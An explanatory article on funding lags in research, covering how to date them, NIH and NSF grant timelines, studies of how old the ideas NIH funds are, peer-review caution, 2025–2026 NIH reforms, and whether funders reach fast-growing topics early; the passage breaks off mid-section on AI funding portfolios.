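# How research funding responds to technological breakthroughs, and how long it takes

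## What a funding lag is and how it can be dated

A funding lag is the time between a dated technical advance and a dated funding response to it. Most academic research depends on grants, which government agencies and foundations pay in advance to people who have proposed to study something. Budgets set before a breakthrough contain no money for a subject nobody had heard of, so the money usually comes later, sometimes after months and sometimes after a decade. It may go to the new work itself, to safety research (technical work to keep the technology from causing harm), or to governance research (work on the laws, institutions and policies that could direct or restrain it).

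The hard part of measuring a funding lag is choosing which two dates to compare. In medicine, where researchers have measured research delays for decades, the results can be confusing. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on the time between health research and its use. Three well-known estimates all came to 17 years, although they measured different things. Balas and Boren added up delays from separate studies of the path from original research to medical practice. Grant and colleagues traced citations back from advances in the care of newborns. Wratschko's 17 years was the upper limit for the time from drug discovery to sale. Morris and colleagues suspected that the agreement might partly reflect how far back citation indexes and memories reach. They also pointed out that researchers mostly measure publication because it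 is easy to measure, so the totals tend to leave out time spent waiting for a grant.

A difference of a few years in the lag can considerably change the estimated return on research. For British research on heart disease, the same review gives a yearly return from better health of 9% if patients benefit after 17 years, 13% if they benefit after ten, and 6% if they benefit after 25. Some of the delay is useful because testing a treatment for safety takes time.

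### Choosing the two dates

A funding lag starts at a triggering event, which may be the first paper, a decisive demonstration or a public product. The first paper is easy to date, but its importance may be clear only in hindsight. A decisive demonstration, one that convinces specialists, is closer to when a funder could reasonably have acted, but people will disagree about which demonstration was decisive. A public product comes last and is the hardest to miss.

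Researchers can date the end of a funding lag to the first grant on the subject, or to the first dedicated call for proposals, which is a funder's public invitation to apply for money on a specific subject. They can also date it to when the subject reaches a specified share of a budget.

In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) traced seven medical interventions from discovery to use in Britain. They cut a list of nearly 200 possible markers to 11, favouring events with an unambiguous date that an outsider could find. Even so, they called the choice of starting point "to some extent arbitrary" and found that both it and the choice of end point had a major effect on the total. For example, they counted 26 years from the discovery that smoking causes illness to the British ban on television advertising, and 54 years to the wider advertising ban.

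Estimates of a funding lag can differ widely depending on which events are used to date it, as an invented example shows. In March 2010, two physicists publish a recipe for a coating that turns a window into a battery. Another group uses the coating to power a house for a month in March 2014, and a company starts selling it in March 2017. A science agency makes its first grant for work on the coating in March 2013, issues its first dedicated call for proposals in March 2018, and is spending 1% of its energy budget on the technology by March 2020.

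| Counting from | To the first grant (2013) | To the first dedicated call (2018) | To 1% of the budget (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper (2010) | 3 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Demonstration (2014) | −1 year | 4 years | 6 years |
| Product on sale (2017) | −4 years | 1 year | 3 years |

The agency's press office could truthfully say that its call came within a year of the product, while the two physicists could complain, just as truthfully, that it came eight years after their 2010 paper. The eight-year figure is somewhat unfair to the agency, which in 2010 would have seen hundreds of papers that seemed about as promising, most of which went nowhere. The one-year figure makes the agency look too quick, because a breakthrough's promise is already obvious by the time a product is in the shops.

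The first grant is a weak marker because a single small award sets the date, and a broader search term may turn up an earlier one. A budget share is more reliable, but someone has to choose the threshold and decide which grants count. Probably no pair of dates is best for every purpose, but a lag is almost meaningless unless both dates are given.

### Where the time goes

The path from an advance to the first results of the funding that follows it has six stages: recognition, decision, call for proposals, review and award, hiring, and first results. Different people control different stages, so two lags of equal length can have different causes.

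Recognition means that someone with influence over a budget notices that the advance matters. At an agency, this is often a program officer, a staff scientist who manages grants in one field and relies heavily on what its researchers report. Some funders also search publication data for emerging topics. *A Bibliometric Model for Identifying Emerging Research Topics* (Wang, 2017) defines these by novelty, fast growth, coherence and scientific impact, but a count of papers can rise only after researchers have written them. A legislature then decides whether to fund a new programme, an agency's directors decide whether to shift money within an existing one, and senior staff or donors decide at a foundation.

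Some grants don't need a decision of this kind. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) distinguishes top-down programmes, in which the funder picks the subject and then asks for applications, from investigator-initiated ones, in which researchers propose their own. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the dominant funder of American biomedical research, mostly makes investigator-initiated grants. A researcher who reads an exciting paper can apply to a standing programme at once, so the invented agency could make a grant in 2013 without forming any view on window batteries.

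When funding depends on a call, writing and approving that call adds to the lag. According to *I Wrote Research Funding Announcements for NIH for 22 Years* (formernih, 2026), a former program official's pseudonymous account, staff used to define the gap with outside experts, an advisory council reviewed the text, and approval took from a few weeks to a few months. During the COVID-19 emergency, NIH issued calls within weeks. The former official says the wait is now six months or more because political appointees and the White House budget office must also approve each call. *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, an executive order of August 2025, requires senior appointees across the US government to approve calls and review awards before agencies issue them, and explicitly makes scientific reviewers' advice non-binding.

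Public agencies review proposals and award grants in a fairly standard way. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gives applicants at least 90 days to write a proposal. A program officer usually sends it to at least three outside experts, weighs their comments along with the balance of the program, and recommends to a division director whether to fund it. NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months. A separate office then commits the money, generally within another 30 days for universities. If everything goes to plan, the process takes about ten months from the call for proposals to the award.

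Applicants submit 2.3 proposals on average for each award they get. The *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, reports that NSF aims to meet the six-month mark for 75% of applicants in 2026. According to the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process*, the agency also relaxed its usual requirement of three or more reviews in late 2025 so that it could get money out faster.

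At NIH, outside scientists score each application and an advisory council then considers it. NIH's *Grants Process Overview* puts the award seven to ten months after submission. That chart is undated and may now understate the wait, which has grown over the past two years according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026).

A foundation can move faster, largely because fewer people have to agree. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how that large American grantmaker, formerly called Open Philanthropy, makes grants. A staff member typically finds a promising recipient, talks to them, and writes a short case for senior colleagues. An investigation follows, which takes one to three months, or four to six for a complex commitment. Leadership often decides within two weeks, and a partner organisation then makes legal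 checks and pays the grant. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for an American nonprofit, 50 for an American university and 76 for a university abroad. An American university therefore waits perhaps three to five months from the start of the investigation to payment. Coefficient Giving issues open calls only occasionally, so most of its grants have no call from which to date the lag.

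Hiring depends on the grant recipient, the university, and whether anyone suitable wants the job. Persuading an established researcher to change subjects can take extra money, called the switching cost. The timing of the first results depends on the research itself and then on journals. Among the American AIDS trials included in a review by Morris and colleagues, the median time from registration to publication was 5.5 years, less than half of which was spent running the trial.

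The stages overlap, so adding up their full lengths would overstate the total. In Hanney and colleagues' example of screening for swollen abdominal arteries, a community study began in 1984 and reported in 1991, but the first large randomised trial started in 1989. They therefore counted five years for the community study instead of seven.

### Three delays that go by one name

A funding lag is the time between an advance and the funding that follows it. People often confuse it with the time between an award and the papers, trained students or working laboratories it pays for. An agency can respond to a breakthrough within months and still see few results for years if nobody in the field is free to do the work. In that case, a faster agency response would not help much.

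People who study dangerous technologies worry about a different delay, the time between a new capability and the safety or governance research on it. This delay can contain both of the others. Suppose the window coating sheds a toxic dust. The product goes on sale in March 2017, the agency makes its first grant on the dust in March 2021, and the first solid toxicology paper comes out in March 2023. Safety research has trailed the capability by six years, with four spent waiting for money and two doing the work. If a toxicologist on a university salary had tested the dust in 2018 without a grant, the research would have come much sooner, but the funding lag would still have been four years.

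Comparing two responses to the same advance avoids some of the uncertainty about which starting date to use. The agency issued its call for work on the coating in 2018 and made its first grant for safety research on the dust in 2021. The gap between them is three years whether both are dated from the paper, the demonstration or the product. The end points don't quite match, because a first grant usually takes less to achieve than a first call, so three years if anything understates how far the safety funding lagged.

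### When the money comes first

Two of the entries in the table above are negative because the funding came before the breakthrough. Azoulay and Li describe a grant as an upfront payment for research whose output nobody can fully specify beforehand, and some grants end up producing the breakthrough. NSF gave a young computer scientist, Ronald Rivest, a grant titled "concrete computational complexity". He used it to develop the RSA encryption method with Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. They published it in 1978, and secure internet commerce came to rely on it. NSF also supported the discovery of a heat-tolerant bacterium in Yellowstone National Park, described in 1969. In the 1980s Kary Mullis and the Cetus Corporation used the bacterium to develop the polymerase chain reaction, the standard way of copying DNA. The cancer drug Gleevec drew on NIH grants from the 1960s onward, long before anyone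 thought of treating leukaemia that way.

Measured from the polymerase chain reaction, the Yellowstone money has a lag of minus ten years or more. But that money was not a response to the breakthrough, and it would be odd to credit the funder with foresight. Azoulay and Li stress that the same agencies paid for many projects that failed or led to only small gains, and anyone who works backwards from famous successes will find early grants behind them. Proactive funding is money that a funder commits with a particular capability in mind, before that capability exists or is widely recognised, a definition that excludes the RSA grant.

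In 1958 NIH set up a dedicated review panel for genetics, whose members organised symposia and wrote standards for research methods. Over the next 20 years, applications in the field grew about tenfold. Genetics was already advancing quickly, so the panel doesn't account for all of that growth. But in a case like this, funding and advances drive each other, so a single lag from one to the other describes the history poorly.

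### What grant records show and miss

Public grant databases are one of the two main kinds of evidence for dating a funding response. NIH RePORTER and NSF's award search, for example, list each grant with its recipient, dates, amount and a short description. They omit rejected proposals, so a subject with no grants may be one that the agency refused to fund or one that nobody applied to study. They also don't record when someone decided that the subject mattered.

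Smaller gaps in the data can mislead too. Grant Witness is a project that tracks disrupted American grants. Its *Overdue Grant Renewals at NIH and AHRQ* (2026) excludes student fellowships because the public data don't distinguish an overdue renewal from a fellowship that ended early when the student graduated. Private funders choose what to publish. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* explains that entries usually appear within a few months of the grant, some combine several similar grants, and in rare cases the organisation omits a grant from its database to protect the recipient's safety or privacy.

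The other kind of evidence is the line in a published paper where authors thank their funders. These acknowledgements link money to actual research, which a database often can't do. But they appear only once a paper is published, and they seldom show how much of the work a grant paid for. Morris and colleagues cite a study of passive smoking research that measured the time from the start of funding to the first publication on health effects. It was about three years for positive findings and five to seven for negative ones. A search of acknowledgements will therefore date a funding response years too late and miss money that led to no paper.

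Recent changes at NIH have made two of the end dates less useful. By the former official's count, NIH published 756 calls in 2024, 120 in 2025 and 14 in roughly the first ten weeks of 2026. In *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape*, Lorsch (2026) explains the agency's view that narrow calls had become a burden and that broad ones leave researchers freer to propose their own ideas. By Lorsch's count, the number of calls open to applicants fell from more than 800 to fewer than 500 during 2025.

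NIH awards did not fall in step with its dedicated calls for proposals. AAMC reports that new and competing grants dropped 19% in the 2025 fiscal year but were only 2% below the 2024 level by the end of the 2026 fiscal year. So the absence of a dedicated call since 2025 is poor evidence that NIH has ignored a subject. NIH has also begun to pay for more projects in full at the outset. Such grants made up an estimated 10% of its competitive research project grants in 2024 and 22% in 2026. Paying upfront can make a subject's share of the yearly budget jump even when no more research is being done.

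## The National Institutes of Health and the age of the ideas it funds

The funding lag for one technology is weak evidence of whether an agency is slow to fund new ideas in general. In *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020) dated the ideas in almost a million American biomedical papers and counted how often NIH had helped pay for the work. Papers that used very recent ideas had NIH funding less often than papers whose newest idea was at least seven years old. Mikko Packalen is an economist at the University of Waterloo. Jay Bhattacharya, then at Stanford's medical school, became director of NIH in 2025 and has since used the paper to argue for changes in how the agency chooses grants.

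### How a paper gets an idea vintage

Packalen and Bhattacharya dated ideas using the Unified Medical Language System, a curated list of more than five million biomedical terms, including genes, drugs and diseases. They searched for these terms in the titles and abstracts of more than 24 million papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. They treated the year a term first appeared there as the idea's year of origin. A paper's idea vintage is the year of origin of the newest idea it uses.

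Packalen and Bhattacharya sorted the terms into 127 types and looked for the newest idea of each type in a paper, so most papers have several vintages. Suppose a cardiology journal publishes a paper in 2014 whose abstract mentions a gene first named in 2009, another gene from 1992 and a drug from 1985. The paper counts once as work on genes, with a vintage of 2009, and once as work on drugs, with a vintage of 1985. If the journal belonged to two of the database's 125 subject categories, the paper would count four times. The average paper from the 2010s counted about ten times. This method gives extra weight to abstracts full of technical terms, but the conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with whole papers.

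The researchers identified each paper's funders from the acknowledgements recorded in MEDLINE. They kept only papers whose first author worked in the United States, because NIH mostly funds Americans and American scientists tend to use newer ideas than scientists elsewhere. Among American papers from the 2010s, 46% reported NIH funding and fewer than 6% reported money from any other funder.

An idea's vintage is the date of the word for it, and an idea can circulate for years before it gets its lasting name. If the curators never added that name, the idea isn't counted. Mentioning a new gene in an abstract is also a weaker sign of novelty than building an experiment around it. These errors are probably tolerable across a million papers, but they make the vintage a poor way to date any single breakthrough.

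### NIH funding by age of idea

Among the 992,633 papers published from 2010 to 2016, the NIH funding rate was over 60% for work whose newest idea was 10 to 25 years old, and about 50% for work that used very recent ideas or only long-established ones. Packalen and Bhattacharya concluded that ideas need 7 to 10 years to mature before NIH support reaches its higher level.

The percentages depend on the sample. An earlier version of the study, *Does the NIH Fund Edge Science?* (Packalen and Bhattacharya 2018), used 1,478,475 papers from the same years and reported figures of over 55% and about 45%. The gap was about ten percentage points in both versions.

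The low rate for the newest ideas seems to be recent. In papers from the 1990s, work on very recent ideas had NIH funding at least as often as work on old ones. The decline since then is statistically significant, and it happened while NIH was setting up programmes to reward riskier proposals.

NIH supports new ideas mainly in basic science. Papers that mention a newly discovered gene or protein are much more likely to have NIH funding than papers that mention only old ones. For clinical ideas this preference almost disappears, and papers on new drugs have NIH funding much less often than papers on old drugs. Packalen and Bhattacharya suggested in 2018 that NIH leaves patented drugs to the companies that profit from them, which may be sensible. If a company pays for research on its new drug immediately, the drug has no significant funding lag, but it still lowers the share of papers on new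 ideas that have NIH funding.

NIH also funds some kinds of research far more generously than others. Genomics is among those it favours, and the field is full of new ideas, so the agency could appear to favour novelty when it only favours genomics. To address this, Packalen and Bhattacharya adjusted for the type of idea and the field of the journal. For example, if NIH had funded 80% of the papers on genes in cancer journals and 40% of the papers on surgical methods in those journals, each funded gene paper would count half as much as a funded surgical paper.

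The 2018 version summarised the result as the NIH funding rate for work using ideas from 1995 or later, divided by the rate for work using no ideas newer than 1970. The unadjusted ratio was 1.26, meaning that the newer work had NIH funding 26% more often. Adjusting for field alone reduced it to 1.14, adjusting for type of idea alone reduced it to 1.05, and adjusting for both reduced it to 1.04. Most of NIH's apparent preference for newer ideas therefore came from favouring kinds of research in which ideas tend to be newer.

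But even after the adjustment, the funding rate in the 2020 paper for work on the most recent ideas is markedly below the average for ideas of all ages. The 1.04 ratio doesn't show this because it groups two-year-old ideas with fifteen-year-old ones. The adjusted rates are better evidence of a delay than the raw ones because they compare new gene research with older gene research in the same field.

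### How much of this is a funding lag

Packalen and Bhattacharya measured how the funding rate changes with an idea's age, not when an idea got its first grant, so their work does not show that NIH takes seven to ten years to fund a new idea. An idea could get its first grant in its first year and still not reach its highest funding rate until its fifteenth. This is the most damaging objection, because it leaves no estimate of the wait, only a difference of about ten percentage points in how often NIH supports work on ideas of different ages. About half of the work on very recent ideas already had NIH money. Many fast-growing topics also appear early in NIH grants, which would be hard to reconcile with a seven-year wait.

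Packalen and Bhattacharya compared papers that used an idea from 2012, say, with papers from the same period that used a different idea from 2000, rather than following individual ideas as they aged. Many ideas from 2012 would soon fall out of use, while an idea from 2000 that scientists were still writing about in 2014 had already proved useful. Some of the higher funding rate for older ideas may therefore reflect quality rather than age. If NIH waited for evidence that ideas were useful, it would still be cautious, but that would be easier to defend than avoiding ideas because they are new.

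The study also covers published papers rather than grant applications, so it can't show whether NIH rejected the newest ideas or never received them. If researchers with very new ideas went to companies instead, or didn't apply because they expected reviewers to turn them down, the NIH rate would fall without any change in how the agency makes decisions. The lack of application data could also hide part of the problem, because work that NIH rejected and nobody else paid for often never became a paper and so isn't counted as unfunded. The study is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are biased, but better evidence that NIH money reaches the newest ideas less often, because researchers who never applied didn't get grants either.

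NIH doesn't usually give outsiders its data on rejected applications. Azoulay (2023) proposed that the agency use this data to check whether reviewers penalise risk when researchers first apply for money for a project.

Packalen and Bhattacharya acknowledged that other funders might have become more willing to fund new ideas. *Provenance and Funding of Extremely Cited Biomedical Articles* offers a rough check by listing the funders of the 100 most-cited biomedical articles from each of three periods. NIH supported 45 of the articles from 2003–2004, 50 from 2013–2014 and 23 from 2023–2024. Companies supported 14, 8 and 22. If other funders have displaced NIH at the frontier of research, they seem to have done so mostly after the years the 2020 study covered. This evidence is far from conclusive, because a highly cited article needn't use new ideas.

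NIH takes most of a year to review and award a grant, and in the passive smoking research described earlier, the first positive findings came about three years after funding began. So a paper on a two-year-old idea was usually funded by a grant written before the idea existed. Many grantees feel free to change course when new results come in, as the geneticist Mario Capecchi did.

This strengthens the claim of a lag in one way and weakens it in another. The 50% figure overstates how often NIH deliberately chose to fund a very new idea, so the wait for the first deliberate grant could be longer than the study suggests. But the ordinary time needed to win a grant and publish would also lower the funding rate for ideas less than about four years old, even if reviewers rated them highly.

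Packalen and Bhattacharya argued in 2018 that ordinary grant delays can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern varies so much between types of idea. A better argument is that applicants also had to wait for reviewers in the 1990s, when the newest ideas were at no disadvantage. Grant delays could account for perhaps the first four years of the dip, but they don't explain why it appeared when it did.

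A related study of human genes gives mixed support. Stoeger and Amaral (2022), in *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes*, dated each gene by the first paper to name it in a title or abstract, then looked at who funded research on genes named one to five years earlier. From 2010 to 2018, papers supported by NIH's genome institute and its general medical institute featured these genes unusually often. The National Cancer Institute supported more than its share of such work in the 1980s and 1990s but less since 2010, while the share of the charity Cancer Research UK stayed high throughout. Across all of NIH's standard research grants (R01s), recent genes were only 6% more common than expected. The cancer institute's record fits the decline since the 1990s, but there is no sign that NIH as a whole disfavors new genes.

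### Cautious panels, preliminary data and older grantees

NIH may have been right to become more cautious, since Packalen and Bhattacharya allow that the ideas of the 2000s may have been less fruitful than those of the 1990s. They also suggest that some grantees feel locked into research plans that were already ageing when the money arrived. But most of the debate has been about whether the panels of scientists who review proposals are too conservative.

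The largest test is *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025), which covers 103,164 rounds of R01 and equivalent funding between 1980 and 2015. Researchers can compete to renew these grants when they end, and Azoulay and Greenblatt tested whether riskier research made renewal less likely. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

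| Sign of risk | Fall in renewal rate | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Results were extreme successes or failures | 9.5 points | 20.5% |
| Papers disrupted earlier work | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| Investigator moved away from past research | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| Topic stood apart from the rest of the field | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

These penalties for risk are large, but Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that more novel research had higher renewal rates, which suggests that panels don't simply dislike new ideas. They stress that risk and novelty are different. For example, a scientist can use a new method to answer a routine question. The penalty for risk still appeared steeper when the research was more novel, and it was also steeper for new investigators.

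Azoulay and Greenblatt could study only projects that NIH had already funded once. They regard their estimates of the penalty for risk as a lower bound because panels may have already rejected the riskiest proposals. Some of the penalty may be deserved, since reviewers have good reason not to renew a failed project. But among the grants that NIH did renew, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often, so reviewers probably penalized risk too heavily.

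Part of the problem may be that agencies typically rank proposals by average score. Reviewers tend to disagree about novel proposals, so a proposal that excites one reviewer and worries another can lose to one that everybody finds solid. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) offers this as an explanation for cautious funding. In its experiment, biomedical researchers did not choose projects the way the agencies do.

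Some NIH officials agree that review panels are cautious. In an August webinar, Nora Volkow, director of NIH's drug abuse institute, called them "very conservative" about innovative ideas (transcript in NIH 2026). She said many top-scoring applications proposed essentially what the institute had already funded for years. When stimulus money let the institute fund applications just beyond its usual cutoff, staff later found no difference in results between those projects and the ones that had made the cutoff. Volkow was defending a new policy, but the institute had been funding proposals out of rank order long before it.

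There is less evidence about preliminary data. Reviewers like to see early results, which applicants need money to produce. NIH offers a smaller grant, the R21, for exploratory work. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) point out that researchers use it to prepare for an R01 application, which gives them a strong incentive to choose work they can publish quickly. They also doubt that such a small, short grant encourages much risk-taking. NIH's imaging and bioengineering institute has a version of the R21 for new investigators that requires no preliminary data. The demand for early results plausibly delays new ideas, but this is inferred from incentives, which give little indication of how long the delay is.

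NIH grantees have grown older. *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States* puts the average age of principal investigators, the scientists who lead funded projects, at 39 in 1980 and 51 in 2008. According to NIH (2026), the average age at a first R01-type grant rose from 38 in 1995 to 42 in 2025. SIEPR's *Encouraging Edge Science through NIH Funding Practices*, a policy brief in which Packalen and Bhattacharya summarised their study, links this ageing to caution, because younger scientists are more likely to try out new ideas. But grantees were already getting older in the 1980s and 1990s, when the newest ideas were at no disadvantage, so age may have contributed but is unlikely to be the main cause.

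### What NIH changed under Bhattacharya

In August 2025, *Advancing NIH's Mission Through a Unified Strategy* (Bhattacharya, 2025) announced that all of NIH's institutes would follow common principles when choosing grants. In November, NIH (2025) told them to stop relying on paylines from January 2026. A payline is a cutoff score that usually determined which applications got funded, and about half of the institutes had used one. Staff must now consider the full reviews along with the institute's priorities, the applicant's career stage and existing NIH funding, and how money is spread around the country.

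In *Advancing Gold Standard Science to Address America's Chronic Disease Crisis*, Bhattacharya (2026) cites the 2020 paper in support of this change and lists giving priority to novel ideas among its goals. However, NIH's list of the written policy's core principles includes career stage and geography but not the novelty of ideas. A footnote to the policy's ban on paylines cites the August 2025 executive order that gave political appointees more control over grants.

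Ending paylines could still help with the averaging problem. At the August webinar, Jon Lorsch, who oversees NIH's grants to outside researchers, pointed out that a proposal its three reviewers score 3, 3 and 3 can get the same final score as one scored 1, 3 and 6. Institute staff can now consider more than the final score and back the proposal that divided the panel. This will help new ideas only if the staff are more willing to take risks than the reviewers.

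The panels have changed little. In their policy brief, Packalen and Bhattacharya wanted more accomplished young scientists on panels, more tolerance of failure and a concrete measure of novelty for reviewers. NIH says its review criteria are staying the same. It also now tells its institutes to support a wide range of topics, which could work against new ideas. Packalen and Bhattacharya warned in 2020 that spreading money more evenly across research areas would probably make NIH-funded work less novel unless panels became less conservative, because much of the novelty came from NIH favouring fast-moving areas.

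Other reforms focus on people. NIH gave R01-type grants to 1,648 early-stage investigators in the 2026 fiscal year, the most on record and 25% above the ten-year average. It has also consulted researchers on a proposed cap on simultaneous grants (NIH, *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap*, 2026). And it plans to make wider use of the R35, which funds an investigator's overall research rather than a single project. The R35 may matter most for very new ideas, because a scientist who holds one can take up an idea without waiting for another grant.

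Critics worry that officials who can now fund a novel proposal despite a mediocre score could also reject an excellent one for political reasons. Ginexi (2026) told a House committee in *Ginexi Written Testimony* that score thresholds had given peer review its structural integrity. WashU's *NIH Priorities in FY2026* warned the university's researchers that even applications scoring in the top 5% might not get funded. It also predicted fewer new awards because NIH was paying for more projects upfront, leaving fewer openings for ideas that nobody had funded yet. The AAMC figures given earlier show that new and competing grants were almost back to their 2024 level by the end of the 2026 fiscal year. But Ginexi also counted at least 5,468 grants that NIH had terminated or suspended by April 2026.

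It is too early to measure whether NIH now funds newer ideas. If grants from the January 2026 round take about three years to produce their first papers, an analysis of how old the ideas in those papers are couldn't detect any change until around 2029.

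## Whether funders reach fast-growing topics early

Packalen and Bhattacharya started from published papers and asked who had funded them. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, instead started from topics that later grew quickly and looked for the first grant that mentioned each one, covering eight funders in Europe and the United States. The topics came from a computer program that searches for emerging ones. NIH grants had mentioned 56 of the program's 63 successful picks before the program first listed them, with a median lead of almost five years. But the candidate topics that NIH had funded took off hardly more often than candidates in general.

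Sébastien Gracia has a financial interest in Loxyn, the French company that owns the program and sells its lists. Loxyn has not published how the program works or how it chooses its candidates. The grant records are public, so anyone can check when a funder first mentioned a topic. The findings about funders are therefore easier to trust than those about the program, although they still depend on which topics the program chose.

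### What counts as a fast-growing topic

An emerging topic has few papers a year now and many later, but each study sets its own threshold. Gracia tracked topics in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and took stock on 30 June of each year from 2017 to 2022. A topic is a "champion" if its yearly number of papers at least triples between the year before a stocktaking and the third year after it, and reaches at least 100. For the 2019 stocktaking, a topic with 40 papers in 2018 would need 120 in 2022, and one with 20 would need 100. A topic that shrinks by 30% or more is a "failure".

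Topics rarely triple. Only 1.4% of those that Gracia tracked became champions, and the median topic grew by 18%. The program first narrows the topics to a pool of candidates, of which 20.2% became champions and 13.0% failures. A funder that chose candidates at random would therefore pick a champion about 20% of the time.

This comparison is demanding because a funder gets no credit for avoiding unpromising topics the program had already excluded. NIH could choose far better than chance among all biomedical topics and still look mediocre against this pool.

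Other definitions are much looser. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) grouped papers that cite one another into clusters. It called a cluster's growth exceptional if its share of the world's papers rose by more than 8% a year from its previous peak. A cluster now at its peak would have to increase its share by about 26% in three years. Its number of papers would have to grow by roughly a third, because science as a whole keeps growing. The threshold came partly from a business rule of thumb that markets growing by 10% a year are promising.

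Even with the same percentage threshold, the number of fast-growing clusters depends on whether researchers apply it to past or predicted growth. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, found 50,076 clusters that had grown by an average of at least 8% over the previous three years. Using a forecasting model that also includes a cluster's peak year and the age of the work it cites, CSET predicted that only 4,187 would grow that fast over the next three.

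All these rules measure how much researchers write about a topic, which is an imperfect guide to whether it deserves funding. COVID-19 is one of the failures on the program's list because papers about it became less common after the pandemic.

### How early the first grants came

Gracia searched the titles and descriptions of grants made since 2010 for each topic's exact name, ignoring capitals, punctuation and a final "s". Gracia counted a topic as funded if at least one grant matched. For the 63 champions, Gracia then compared the date of the first matching grant with the first June in which the program made the topic one of its 20 picks for the year.

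| Funder | Champions named before the program listed them (of 63) | Median lead for those topics | Funded candidates that became champions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 56 | 57.6 months | 20.8% |
| UK Research and Innovation | 48 | 48 months | 24.7% |
| European Commission | 46 | 29 months | 27.0% |
| NSF | 42 | 47 months | 24.9% |
| ANR, the French research agency | 32 | 31 months | 25.2% |
| Wellcome, a British charity | 23 | 43 months | 25.5% |
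| Gates Foundation | 8 | 26 months | 22.8% |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | 4 | 24 months | 34.8% |
| All candidates | | | 20.2% |

Each median covers only the topics the funder named first, so Wellcome's 43 months leaves out the 40 champions it named later or never named. The low counts for the last two funders mean little because both publish only about one sentence per grant, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's published grants start only in 2018.

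A dating error originally inflated NIH's lead to 87.6 months. An NIH project can run for many years through repeated renewals, and Gracia had dated each project by its first year while reading the text of its later renewals. If a project began in 2010 and its 2020 renewal mentioned a new topic, it counted as a 2010 grant on that topic. Gracia corrected this by dating each annual record separately and reading only that record's text. The median lead fell by 30 months, but the number of champions that NIH had named first fell only from 58 to 56. Anyone who searches NIH projects by start date could easily make the same mistake.

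Searching only for a topic's exact name can make a funder look later than it was. Gracia first reported that, for each of four funders, the program had reached at least ten champions before the funder did. Most of these cases disappeared after a search for former names. Wellcome, for example, had funded work on *Clostridium difficile* before biologists renamed the bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. In the end, Gracia claimed no lead for the program over any funder. The finding that grants came early is more believable because a company that sells early detection would have preferred the opposite result.

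False name matches can also make a funder seem to have funded a topic earlier than it did. One grant matched a topic only because a county had the same name. Short acronyms are a bigger problem. "SOF" can mean sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug approved in 2013, but embryo researchers have used it since the 1970s for a fluid they grow embryos in. Gracia checked the 34 early records that an automatic labelling service had linked to the drug and found that 26 were false matches. Leaving out two short acronyms reduces NIH's median lead to 52.6 months. Gracia has not yet checked a sample of the grant matches by hand, so other errors may remain.

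The 57.6 months is measured to the date the program first listed a topic. No advance happened on that date, so the figure is not a negative funding lag. Because the lists begin in June 2017, a topic that took off in 2014 could not appear on one until three years later, and the delay would lengthen NIH's apparent lead. The figure is better evidence that NIH usually had at least one grant in place before a topic became large than of how many years ahead NIH was.

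### Early grants across a very wide range of topics

NIH named so many champions early partly because it funds work in almost every area of biomedicine. The agency produced about 1.2 million annual grant records between 2010 and 2025. According to CSET's *The NIH's Impact on Research and Innovation*, papers from NIH-funded projects make up 1% of the world's research articles but appear in about half of all research clusters and in 92% of those in medicine.

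With a funding portfolio that wide, an early grant is weak evidence of foresight. Of the candidates that NIH had funded, 20.8% became champions and 12.3% became failures, compared with 20.2% and 13.0% of all candidates. Most of the other large public funders did slightly better. Of all eight funders, only the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative passed the threshold Gracia had set in advance, 1.5 times the rate for all candidates. Most of its successes came from single-cell biology and a related method for mapping gene activity in tissue. It had chosen one area well, but the sample is small, and the topics it funded also failed more often than average.

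One matching grant is a very low threshold, so Gracia also looked at the 20 candidates that each funder had named in the most grants each year. NIH's success rate was again 20.8%, while UK Research and Innovation and the European Commission both reached 35.8%. Random choice would have given 22.3%. The two European funders seem to have concentrated their grants somewhat on growing topics, while NIH does not seem to have done so. This measure still counts grants rather than money.

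On the same measure, 70.8% of the program's picks became champions. That figure is hard to interpret because Gracia developed the program using the same years, knowing how the topics had turned out. A fairer test will come in 2029 and 2030, when Gracia opens sealed lists of predictions.

Funding a topic very early may make it harder to choose well, but the evidence doesn't justify delaying grants. Among topics that Wellcome had first named at least five years before a stocktaking, 18.2% became champions, compared with 31.9% of those it had first named within the previous two years. NIH's rates were 17.4% and 26.6%. Waiting may help a funder avoid topics that won't grow, but the gap could also arise because a topic that got its first grant long ago is usually older, and older topics have often finished growing. When Gracia instead dated Wellcome's funding from each topic's first appearance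 in the literature, topics funded before they appeared did about as well as those funded more than two years after.

### Six funders' AI portfolios in 2020

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) studied a similar question about AI in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*. They sorted 104.9 million papers into about 127,000 clusters and found 600 in which most papers were about AI. Using a forecasting model, they identified 161 of these (26.8%) as likely to increase their share of world research by at least 8% a year between May 2020 and May 2023.

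They then used the acknowledgements in papers to see which clusters each of six funders favoured. A funder counted as a contributor to a cluster if it had supported a larger share of the papers there than in its median AI cluster, so each funder contributed to about half of the 600 clusters. If a funder had ignored growth prospects, about 26.8% of the clusters it contributed to should have been on the fast-growing list.

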